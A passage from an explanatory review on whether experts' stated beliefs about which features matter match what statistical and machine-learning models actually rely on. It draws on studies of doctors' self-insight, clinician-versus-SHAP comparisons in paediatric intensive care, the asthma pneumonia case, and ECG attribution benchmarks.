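The doctors were right that cholesterol mattered most, but they believed they had used many more cues than the regressions could detect. On average, a doctor gave a nonzero stated weight to about ten of the 13 cues, but only about four had a statistically significant fitted weight. Harries also found an average of about four such cues when doctors made decisions about migraine drugs and hormone replacement therapy, and when they estimated patients' risk of heart disease.

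The gap between ten cues and four probably overstates the doctors' error, because a regression on 130 cases can miss small effects. If the equation explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have to reach about 0.13 to be significant. A doctor who consistently gave family history a weight of 0.1 would usually appear to ignore it. But the mean fitted weights, which do not depend on this threshold, also differ from what the doctors said. Diabetes and family history had the same median stated weight, but the mean fitted weight for diabetes was two and a half times that for family history.

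Evans and colleagues found that doctors were probably right when they said they had not used a cue, but might or might not have been right when they said they had used one. Their accuracy about unused cues is less impressive than it sounds, because the regressions found no significant effect for about nine of the 13 cues. A doctor who denied using cues at random would therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time.

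The researchers' explanation is that doctors know these risk factors are medically relevant but cannot weigh so many at once. If so, a doctor's stated weights could be a reasonable guide to what predicts heart disease but a poor guide to what drove the doctor's own prescriptions.

Medical knowledge may not be enough to predict even the direction of a cue's effect. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of heart disease, which is a reason to treat high cholesterol, yet 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers and only three were significantly more likely. In the interviews, 11 said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe and 19 said less likely, some because they thought the drug would be wasted on a smoker and others because they wanted to pressure the patient to quit. When Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) asked 20 doctors to think aloud about six cases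 in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, smoking again counted in favour of treatment for some doctors and against it for others.

### Where stated weights come from

Earlier studies had found similar mismatches, mostly among clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers assessing shares. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) quotes their review as saying that the studies that compared the two sets of weights "all found serious discrepancies". But Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found some agreement, because they had found hardly any other evidence that people can accurately report what influences them.

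They argue that people do not produce such reports by observing their own thinking. They first note that the reports are often wrong, even moments after the event. In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. People also report influences that were not there. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

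Nisbett and Wilson next argue that outsiders make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced their judgements. Other participants, who had not seen the application, estimated how each detail would influence such judgements.

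| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The outsiders could not have observed the readers' thinking, so Nisbett and Wilson see no need to assume that the readers had observed it either. They propose that both groups relied on general theories, many learned from their culture, about what ought to affect a judgement. These theories work well for judgements of intelligence, where people broadly agree on what counts as evidence, but poorly for judgements of liking.

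A stockbroker may state her weights fairly accurately because she remembers the rules she learned in training, so a correct report does not prove self-observation. Nisbett and Wilson therefore want studies to include a control, such as asking the expert for her weights before she sees the cases, or asking her what weights a typical colleague would use. Her later report would show insight into her own judgement only if it predicted her decisions better than these answers did. Evans and colleagues did not include such a control.

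The high correlations make the evidence from the job application look stronger than it is, because each one compares group averages for only five details. Averaging also hides what individual readers may have known about themselves. If the spilled coffee made one reader warm to the applicant and put another off, and both said so, their accurate reports would cancel out. Judgement analysis avoids this problem by fitting a separate equation to each person.

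To examine what doctors' stated weights reflect, Harries gave 30 of the doctors more cholesterol cases on a computer that hid each cue until the doctor chose to see it. The doctors looked at more cues than affected their decisions. How often they looked at a cue predicted its fitted weight as accurately as their stated weights did. When stating weights, they may have remembered which cues they had looked at and assumed that those cues had influenced them. Alternatively, a general idea of what a good doctor considers may have shaped both what they looked at and what they said. Harries found support for both explanations.

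### Unstable weights and recognised policies

*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a person's judgement policy, one by statistics and the other by asking her. Either attempt can go wrong, so a mismatch between them does not always mean that the expert lacks insight.

Statistical estimates of the weights become unreliable when cues are correlated, as the two blood pressure readings are, because different sets of weights can then fit the same decisions almost equally well. If two cues have a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on each weight is about three times as large as it would be for uncorrelated cues. An expert's description of her policy could therefore be correct even if it differs from the fitted weights.

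This objection hardly applies to Evans and colleagues, who kept the correlations between cues low. A correlation of 0.20 between two cues increases the margin of error by only about 2%. But the low correlations made the patients less realistic, since many of these cues occur together in real life.

Insight can look better when cues are correlated. Harries describes experiments in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) that compared people's stated and fitted weights for 12 cues. The average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.92 when the cues were correlated and 0.69 when they were not.

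Asking people for weights can also fail because they may understand their own policies but be unable to put them into numbers. In two studies of judgements about job offers and possible room-mates, Reilly and Doherty instead showed people a set of policies and asked them to pick out their own. People recognised their own policies far more often than chance, so they knew something about how they had judged.

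However, people may need only a little self-knowledge to recognise their own policy. A doctor who knows she is reluctant to treat smokers could find hers by looking for a negative weight on smoking, without realising that she ignores family history. Reilly and Doherty noted that the task depends on knowing how one's own policy differs from other people's.

Harries tried a similar test on 32 of the Plymouth doctors, on average ten months after the original task. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights, one their own and the rest from randomly chosen colleagues, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart 25% of the time. The doctors did this once with fitted weights and once with stated weights. According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, they were no better at identifying their stated weights than their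 fitted ones. This result is hard to interpret because, after such a long delay, the doctors may have forgotten what they said. Based on her research as a whole, Harries rejected the idea that the doctors had good insight but could not express it.

### Judging someone else's model

When an expert says which features drive a hospital's or a bank's model, she can use the same general theories that people seem to use to explain their own decisions. She is therefore likely to make the same mistake of naming features because they ought to matter. A researcher can also use the control that Nisbett and Wilson proposed here, asking the expert to rank the features before she sees any of the model's predictions and again afterwards. If the second ranking describes the model no better than the first, seeing the predictions has not improved her account of it.

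An expert also knows things about herself that she cannot know about a model. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they paid attention to and what they intended. A doctor who refuses the drug to smokers to make them quit knows that plan, but an outsider who sees only her prescriptions may not. So even a doctor who described her own policy perfectly might be no better than anyone else at describing a model's.

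An expert with poor self-insight may still be right about a model. If Evans and colleagues are right, the doctors neglected family history because they could not weigh so many cues at once, which a computer can do. A model trained to predict heart disease might rely heavily on family history, as most of the doctors believed they did. Their stated weights would then describe the model better than they described the doctors' own decisions.

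## Clinicians' rankings and learned models of hospital risk

*Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors' beliefs about risk with models trained on the same kind of patients, using records of 8,464 admissions to National Taiwan University Hospital between 2010 and 2019. In 1,166 of these admissions (13.8%), the child went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The researchers trained the models to identify these cases from up to 41 features, including age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood tests.

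Their best model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.987 on admissions not used in training, compared with 0.885 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who needed early intensive care than to one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Liu and colleagues then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. The second used the average ratings of three specialists in children's infectious diseases, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, who rated each feature's importance on a five-point scale. The table shows the top five features in each ranking.

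| SHAP ranking of the random forest | Paediatricians' ranking |
|---|---|
| Lowest pulse rate | Immunodeficiency |
| Highest body temperature | Lowest oxygen saturation |
| Age | Solid tumours |
| Lowest diastolic blood pressure | Respiratory disease |
| Cardiovascular disease | Cardiovascular disease |

Only cardiovascular disease appears in both columns, though the two top tens had three features in common: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and the lowest systolic blood pressure. Liu and colleagues think this overlap helps to explain the model and answers the criticism that it is a black box. But an overlap of three is close to what chance would produce. Two random selections of ten features from the same list of 41 would share 2.4 on average, and three or more almost half the time.

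Counting shared features can also understate agreement. The model had separate features for the lowest diastolic, lowest systolic and initial systolic blood pressure, which overlap heavily. SHAP ranked diastolic pressure fourth and the paediatricians had systolic pressure in their top ten, so blood pressure ranked high in both lists. The paediatricians' order is also imprecise. An average of three ratings on a five-point scale can take only 13 values, so many of the roughly 40 features must be tied.

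The paediatricians rated how much each feature matters when judging whether a child needs intensive care. That is a question about patients, so even a precise ranking from many more doctors would not have tested whether doctors know what the model relies on. The researchers also did not test how faithfully the SHAP ranking reflects the model. The study shows that the two rankings differ, but not which one describes the model better.

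### Predicting what doctors will do

The model largely predicted decisions by the hospital's own doctors, who choose which children go to intensive care. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, warn that a clinical model may learn the next step a clinician will probably take instead of offering new insight. A model of transfers resembles the judgement analysis that Evans and colleagues applied to family doctors, except that it combines the decisions of a whole hospital. Since doctors often misjudge what drives their own decisions, the paediatricians could have described the dangers of pneumonia correctly and still been wrong about why their colleagues transferred a child.

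How the hospital's data were assembled may also have affected the model. The features came from the first 24 hours, but only from readings taken before any transfer to intensive care. A child who stayed on the ward all day probably had more readings than one who left after an hour, and some would have been taken during sleep, when the pulse slows. More readings tend to produce a lower minimum and a higher maximum. The median lowest pulse was 136 beats per minute for early transfers and 104 for the other children, and the median highest temperature was 37.6°C for early transfers and 38.4°C for the others.

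Fewer readings would shift both features in the directions observed, and these were the model's top two features, so the forest may have relied on them partly as a sign of how long a child had been on the ward. Illness could explain some of the difference in pulse, and so could age, since the transferred children were younger and young children have faster pulses. Recalculating the features from the same number of readings for every child would help to separate these explanations. If time on the ward does matter, SHAP could correctly show that the model relies heavily on the lowest pulse, but a paediatrician would misunderstand why.

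### Why a rare condition can rank low

The paediatricians put immunodeficiency and solid tumours among their top features, but both ranked very low in the model, possibly because few children have them. SHAP scores every feature for every patient, and researchers usually rank features by averaging the absolute values of these scores over all patients. A condition that greatly affects the predictions for a few patients can therefore have a low average.

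Suppose a condition adds d to the predicted risk of any patient who has it, and a share p of patients have it. On average, it adds dp to the predictions. SHAP measures each patient against that average, so the condition scores d − dp, or d(1 − p), for a patient who has it and −dp for a patient who does not. The mean absolute score is

p · d(1 − p) + (1 − p) · dp = 2dp(1 − p)

A condition that adds 0.30 to the risk and affects 1% of patients scores 2 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.006. A condition that adds only 0.05 but affects half of the patients scores 0.025, about four times as high, although the first condition has six times the effect on a patient who has it.

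Permutation importance has the same property. If 1% of patients have a condition, shuffling that feature changes its value for only about 2% of all patients, so the model's average error can't rise much.

A doctor who rates the importance of immunodeficiency probably thinks of a child who has it. Her rating and a low SHAP average could then both be correct, because the average also includes patients without the condition. Averaging the SHAP scores only over patients with the condition would give a closer comparison. In the example, the rare condition would score 0.297 and the common one 0.025.

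Liu and colleagues suggest instead that doctors manage children with weak immune systems proactively, which may make early transfer to intensive care less likely. The condition would then add little to the model's prediction, or might lower it, even for children who have the condition. Averaging the condition's contribution over only the affected children would help to tell the two explanations apart, because the average would be large if rarity were the main reason and close to zero or negative if proactive care were.

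### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known example of treatment reversing a risk factor's apparent effect comes from an American project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

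Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek care sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This treatment was apparently so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

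The rule was accurate for patients who had received this care, but it was dangerous to use for deciding who needed it, because a hospital that followed the model might have sent people with asthma home. Caruana adds that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive would want the model to include the pattern, because the insurer is forecasting outcomes under the usual care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team decided against using them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that they could have corrected how a network handled asthma, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

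The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based model had. They were probably right, since the logistic regression had learned it too, but equally accurate models can rely on different features. They could have tested a network by changing the asthma entry in patients' records and rerunning it, but they were mainly concerned about patterns that nobody had thought of.

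In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 features for 14,199 patients, with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate function of each feature and a few functions of pairs of features:

g(probability of death) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added. An analyst can plot each fⱼ to show how the predicted risk changes with feature j. These graphs are the model itself, so the analyst doesn't need a separate explanation method that might misrepresent it. With ten pairs included, the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843).

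The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the old rules had not revealed. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care was the cause here too, but wanted to investigate further before changing the model. Other graphs reflected how hospital staff collected the data. For example, the predicted risk was lower for patients who had no blood urea test, probably because doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy.

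A ranking of features by importance could have hidden the asthma problem. A doctor and a SHAP ranking might both put asthma near the top, even though the doctor believes asthma raises the risk and the model lowers its risk estimate for patients who have it. Averaging absolute SHAP values removes the sign that would show this difference.

The analyst can set the readable model's asthma term to zero or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, because the model could still learn some of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

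The doctors could see what the model relied on by reading the rule. They explained the rule using their knowledge of how hospitals treat people with asthma, which was not among the model's features. Their explanation was an inference from experience, and it would be hard to confirm by experiment because withholding aggressive treatment from some patients with asthma would be unethical.

### Checking a model rule by rule

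Other misleading patterns are less obvious than the asthma rule. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, devised a systematic way to look for them. They used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital from 17 features.

Their method starts with an algorithm called RuleFit, which grows many small decision trees and turns the paths through them into rules. One rule might cover patients over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a low coma score. RuleFit then fits the equation

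score = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

where rₖ is 1 for a patient who meets all the conditions of rule k and 0 for anyone else. A higher score means a greater predicted risk of death. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the coefficients c, which sets most of them to exactly zero. In this case it reduced about 2,000 rules to 126.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then assessed the 126 rules. For each rule, a web page showed typical values for the patients who met it beside those for all patients. The clinicians rated on a five-point scale whether belonging to the group lowered or raised the risk of death, without seeing how many of the patients had died. They took 41 minutes on average, whereas reading thousands of patient records would have been impractical.

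The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the share of patients who died and once by the clinicians' average rating. They then subtracted:

rank difference = rank by deaths − rank by clinicians

For example, if a group ranked 57th by deaths and 100th by the clinicians, the difference would be −43, meaning that the clinicians considered it more dangerous than the records suggested. The two rankings generally agreed. When the researchers divided the rules into five sets by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each set to the next. They then investigated the six rules with the largest differences in each direction.

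| Patients covered by the rule | Clinicians' ranking of risk compared with deaths | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Over about 74, in otherwise fairly good condition | Higher | Clinicians overestimated the danger of age alone |
| Very low coma score, fast pulse, good kidney and lung readings | Higher | The database gave patients with breathing tubes the lowest coma score |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | Lower | Clinicians underestimated these warning signs |
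| High oxygen ratio | Lower | Many of the patients had breathing tubes, which the data did not record |

The coma score measures how responsive a patient is, and a very low score normally indicates grave illness. Staff could not assess patients with breathing tubes, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for them, as the team that maintains it confirmed. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. The clinicians were right about what a very low score usually means, but in this database it often showed only that the patient had a breathing tube.

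The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, so a high value usually indicates healthy lungs. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers filled each gap with the average, 332.6. About 94% of these patients had no breathing tube, whereas about 60% of those with a measured ratio had one. A rule that required a ratio above 336.67 therefore excluded everyone with a filled-in value and selected a group in which most patients had tubes. In this group, 13% of patients with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians had rated the group as low-risk, which was correct for the patients without tubes.

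Experts and a model can also agree on a feature's importance for different reasons, as happened with the oxygen ratio. Gennatas and colleagues trained one random forest to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings, a form of judgement analysis. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature in both. The researchers conclude that the clinicians were responding to what the ratio indicates about the lungs, while the forest that predicted deaths used it to infer which patients had a breathing tube.

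Their evidence that the models used the ratio in this way is indirect. They could predict from the other features, with 97% accuracy, which patients had tubes, but this shows only that the information was available. RuleFit provides stronger evidence, at least for its own model, because some of its rules have a threshold just above the filled-in value. Such a rule separates measured ratios from missing ones, though the difference between 332.6 and 336.67 is not medically important.

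The rank difference measures disagreement between clinicians and the death records, not what the model relies on. A group may have a high death rate while its rule has a small coefficient, because other rules cover the same patients. A large difference also does not show whether the clinicians or the data are wrong. The researchers blamed the data for the differences involving breathing tubes and the clinicians for those involving age and blood urea, and both judgements required evidence beyond the ratings.

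### Using the disagreements to change the model

Gennatas and colleagues next removed the rules with the largest disagreements and refitted the model. Accuracy fell on other patients from the same data, as expected, because RuleFit had chosen the rules to suit those data. They also tested the models on a later release of the database. It contained new patients from the following four years and the original patients, with many values re-extracted and some changed as a result. Removing the disputed rules improved accuracy on both groups. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians agreed most closely with the records, probably because the model had become too simple.

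Models limited to the less disputed rules also needed fewer training cases. Their accuracy on the later release levelled off after about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the later release. Clinical knowledge seems to have helped identify patterns that would still hold when the data changed, although every patient came from one hospital. The clinicians did not need to know how much the original model relied on each rule.

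*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators in two intensive care units. The model used 329 variables to predict, 12 hours ahead, whether a child's breathing tube would be removed successfully, meaning the child did not need it again within 48 hours. RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated whether the children in each rule's group had a better or worse chance of success than the others. Their average ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in success rates between the groups.

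Digitale and colleagues divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so that a given difference counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another. One rule had a difference of only 9 places, but the clinicians were nearly unanimous (standard deviation 0.29), which gave a value of about 31. It therefore counted as a more serious disagreement than a rule with a difference of 22 places and a standard deviation of 1.06, which gave about 21. The researchers recognise a danger in this method, because experts may agree with one another when they share a mistake.

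The largest disagreement concerned children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours and were less sedated than average. The clinicians ranked this group among the most likely to succeed, but none of the group succeeded in the training data. Digitale and colleagues think that the clinicians may have misread the description. A child who is ready to come off a ventilator after 12 hours probably has healthy lungs, but the rule defining the group meant only that the child was still on the ventilator at that point. However, among later patients who fit the rule, 20% succeeded in the same unit and 40% in the other unit. The lack of successes may therefore have been peculiar to the training data, in which case the clinicians were less mistaken than they first appeared.

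Clinicians may also have given too much weight to long periods on a ventilator. They ranked one group, with a median of 612 hours, 8th from the bottom, but its actual success rate put it 26th. The researchers point out that most children eventually come off the ventilator and a long stay does not always make failure more likely.

Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 on later patients in the first unit and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 in the second. Digitale and colleagues consider the improvement in the second unit too small to matter clinically. It may also be slightly exaggerated, because they tried seven versions of the model and had no separate data for choosing the best one. The review of the rules found no major errors in the data. As with transfers to intensive care, the outcome depended partly on staff decisions, and the researchers acknowledge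 that their model mainly predicted when clinicians chose to remove the tube.

### Writing and editing rules

Experts seem to find it easier to assess rules that a program has learned than to write accurate ones themselves. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) asked an expert to describe when cancer patients would need unplanned medical care. He listed seven combinations of symptoms, such as weight gain with shortness of breath. The researchers applied these rules to the daily symptom reports of 214 patients, but the rules identified none of the patients' 54 unplanned consultations or hospital stays.

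Rules learned from the data also performed poorly. They flagged 19% of the diary entries that should have raised an alarm, and only 5% of their alarms were correct. But two cancer specialists could make sense of the learned rules and suggest improvements. The expert's own rules may have failed even if he chose the right symptoms, because they also needed exact thresholds for how severe each symptom had to be. With only one expert and so few events, the study is weak evidence about experts in general.

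Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave experts more control over the model. They trained a random forest on second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou, China, to warn of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen. They extracted 3,198 rules from the forest and used a statistical method to reduce them to 389. Three experts then scored how well each rule fitted clinical knowledge, and the researchers selected 180 rules based on these scores and the rules' accuracy. A panel of 15 experts reviewed patients who had triggered each rule and changed some of its conditions.

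The edited system had an F₁-score of 0.53 on patients from the Boston hospital that Gennatas and colleagues had studied. This score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events that the system caught. The original forest scored between 0.20 and 0.48, depending on the threshold for an alarm. But the edited system's median warning came 20 minutes before an event, compared with about 30 to 40 minutes for the forest. It is also unclear how much the experts contributed to the higher score, because the researchers readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts had edited them.

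These experts removed or rewrote rules they found implausible, which changed the features the system relies on. So if they now described its rules as medically sensible, this would not show that experts can recognise what drives a model.

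## Cardiologists' rules as a yardstick for attribution methods

Researchers can also use experts' rules to grade explanation methods. Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2024) did this in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists diagnose many conditions from ECGs by written rules, so the researchers could list the features a cardiologist checks for each condition. They treated this list as the correct answer and scored 20 feature-ranking methods against it.

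### Three conditions and their rules

Each heartbeat produces a series of waves on an ECG trace. The P wave appears when the heart's upper chambers activate, the QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave when the ventricles recover. A standard ECG records these waves from 12 angles, called leads.

In first-degree atrioventricular block, the signal travels too slowly from the upper chambers to the ventricles. The rule uses only one feature, the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and must exceed 200 milliseconds. The other two conditions are right and left bundle branch block, in which one of the two pathways into the ventricles fails. The ventricle on that side activates late, which widens the QRS complex to more than 120 milliseconds and changes its shape in certain leads. The rule for right block uses seven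 features and the rule for left block uses 14, all of them measurements of the QRS complex.

Mehari and colleagues took between 1,072 and 1,592 records per condition from a public database, half of them from healthy people. Software had measured each trace, and the researchers selected 117 measurements that a cardiologist would typically consider. They trained five kinds of model to distinguish each condition from a healthy heart, and the models were 94% to 100% accurate on test records.

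Applying SHAP, LIME and permutation importance to four of the models gave 12 rankings. Three more came from the models' own internal numbers, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. The other five methods used only the data, without any model. One was the chi-squared test, which checks whether each feature on its own is statistically associated with the diagnosis.

Only the top five features in each ranking counted towards its score. A feature from the cardiologists' rule earned 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth:

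score = 100 × points earned / 15

A ranking with rule features in first, second and fourth place therefore scores 100 × 11/15, or about 73. A second version of the score also gave points for any feature whose correlation with a rule feature was at least 0.7, positive or negative. For left block this added 28 features to the original 14, so a random ranking would average 36 instead of 12.

### What the scores measure

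All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first for atrioventricular block. The table shows scores for the other two conditions.

| Ranking method | Right block, rule features only | Left block, rule features only | Left block, correlated features included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Random forest's own ranking | 79 | 31 | 97 |
| Logistic regression's own ranking | 93 | 33 | 60 |
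| SHAP (four models) | 67–81 | 15–33 | 71–94 |
| LIME (four models) | 28–82 | 2–45 | 61–92 |
| Permutation importance (four models) | 10–52 | 0–33 | 0–60 |

Mehari and colleagues conclude that SHAP, LIME, the chi-squared test and the models' own rankings generally agree well with cardiologists, and that permutation importance does poorly. For left bundle branch block, that agreement depends on counting the correlated features. A method scores 33 if it ranks one rule feature first and has no other rule features in its top five.

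When correlated features count, the chi-squared test has the highest combined score for the two bundle branch blocks. The test doesn't use a model, so its ranking would be the same whatever a model relied on. A method can therefore score well by finding features that separate patients from healthy people, so a high score is weak evidence that the method describes a model correctly.

A low score is also hard to interpret. For left block, all four permutation rankings put the same feature in 56th place in all five runs. Ties are a likely reason, because when many features overlap, shuffling one may not cause any errors. Most features may then score zero and be ranked in an arbitrary order. Permutation importance may have shown correctly that the models' accuracy did not depend on any one of these features.

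The cardiologists' rules are themselves an imperfect answer key. The two features that were worst on their own at separating patients with left block from healthy people are both among the 14 rule features. One model's own ranking scored 60 points, the highest for left block on rule features alone, and 27 of those points came from placing one of these two features second. Yet Mehari and colleagues treat a high rank for a feature that separates the groups poorly on its own as a fault. Such a feature might still be useful in combination with others, as each coin was in the earlier example of two coin tosses.

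Even for atrioventricular block, the rule probably does not fully describe the models. According to the software, 236 of the 796 patients with this diagnosis had a PR interval of 200 milliseconds or less. The best single cut-off for the PR interval, 184 milliseconds, classified 88% of people correctly, while the models reached 94% to 98%. The models probably used other features too, but ranking the PR interval first does not show which ones.

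### The T waves in left bundle branch block

T wave shape in lead I was among the top five features for left block in 12 of the 20 rankings, and T wave shape in lead V6 was among the top five in 10. Neither feature is in the cardiologists' rule, and Mehari and colleagues write that clinicians do not conventionally consider them.

T waves can help distinguish patients with left block from healthy people. In lead I, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 96% of patients with left block had one that was inverted or began with a dip. But a model can ignore a predictive feature, so the methods may still have erred by crediting T waves that the models hardly use.

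Alternatively, the models may have detected a real sign of the condition. Ventricles that activate in an abnormal order also tend to recover in an abnormal order, which alters the T wave. Healio's *Left Bundle Branch Block (LBBB)* lists T waves that point away from the main QRS deflection among the diagnostic criteria, and Queen's University's *Left bundle branch block* describes the same change. Teaching material from Ross University also names T-wave changes as characteristic. The result may therefore be surprising only when compared with the textbook Mehari and colleagues used, which they chose for its simplicity and clarity. They acknowledge that sources differ, and that a textbook may list enough signs for a diagnosis without listing every change.

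Finally, the models may use the T wave as a stand-in for the width of the QRS complex. T-wave shape correlates with QRS duration in leads I (−0.82) and V6 (−0.79). The T wave can be both a real sign of the block and a stand-in for QRS width, because the block changes both.

Comparing patients only with healthy people may also have made T waves look more useful for diagnosis than they are. Only 52% of the patients with atrioventricular block had an upright T wave in lead I, so an abnormal one may be a sign of a problem without identifying which problem it is. In a related study, many of the same researchers trained models to tell all four groups apart. T-wave shape was no longer among the most common top-five features for left block. Neither was QRS duration, presumably because right block also widens the QRS complex. The researchers had prepared the data differently, which may explain some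 of the change.

An analyst could test whether the methods were wrong by changing the T waves in patients' records to upright, leaving the QRS measurements alone and rerunning the model. If the predicted probability of left block stayed the same for all realistic T-wave values, the model would not rely on them. She should change the T-wave features together, since those in other leads might compensate for a single altered one, and look at the probability instead of the diagnosis, which may stay the same even if the probability falls. Upright T waves are rare in left block, so the altered records might be unlike anything in the training data. She could therefore check the result against the unaltered records of the roughly 20 patients with left block and an upright T wave in lead I.

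If the probability did fall, the model would rely on T waves, and the next step would be to test whether they add anything to QRS duration. Among people with nearly the same QRS duration, T-wave shape should help predict the diagnosis only if it carries information of its own and is not just a stand-in for QRS duration. The existing data may be too easy to classify for this test, because QRS duration alone separates the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.996). A better sample would include people whose QRS complex is wide for other reasons. Mehari and colleagues did not run these tests.

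### Can agreement with experts show fidelity?

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human answer keys as a test of fidelity, just as they reject human ratings. An explanation method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, but an expert answer key reflects what the model ought to do. Suppose a model diagnoses left block from T waves alone. A faithful method would put only T-wave features at the top and score 0 on the rule features. A method that wrongly put QRS duration first would score at least 33. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge uses it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

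Even an accurate ECG model could ignore much of the cardiologists' rule, just as the network that Zhang and colleagues trained ignored the objects at the centre of its images.

Those who use experts' answers reply that there is often nothing better. Mehari and colleagues point out that explanation methods lack a ground truth outside artificial datasets. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2025), in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, add that generating artificial data can introduce bias. They worked with a company that makes tissue-paper machines, using data from more than 650 production tests. Process experts and data analysts agreed on whether each feature had low, medium or high importance for recognising the tissue paper's bulk and resistance. For instance, they rated the number of layers high for both, and the strength of the raw paper medium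 for resistance but low for bulk.

Alfeo and colleagues used these ratings to compare SHAP with their own method, which takes cases near the boundary between two classes and looks for a slightly altered version of each that the model classifies differently. The method then restores one feature at a time to its original value and counts how often that alone reverses the classification. It matched the experts' ratings better than SHAP did in most of the settings tested, and the researchers call its results more accurate.

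But the experts had rated the features' predictive value, meaning how informative they could be about the paper. The neural network classified only 82% of cases correctly for bulk and 70% for resistance, so a faithful explanation might show that it relied on the wrong features. Both methods agreed less with the experts on resistance, and Alfeo and colleagues partly attribute this to the network's lower accuracy. If they are right, the ratings are a poor test of the methods when the model is inaccurate.

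Agreement with experts can be a reasonable goal if it is not presented as fidelity. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, want explanations to use groups of inputs that specialists recognise, such as an organ instead of scattered pixels. Their benchmark has six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. One contains 1,015 images from gallbladder operations on which surgeons marked the organs. Each proposed group of pixels is compared with the expert region it matches best:

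alignment = area shared by the group and the region / area covered by either

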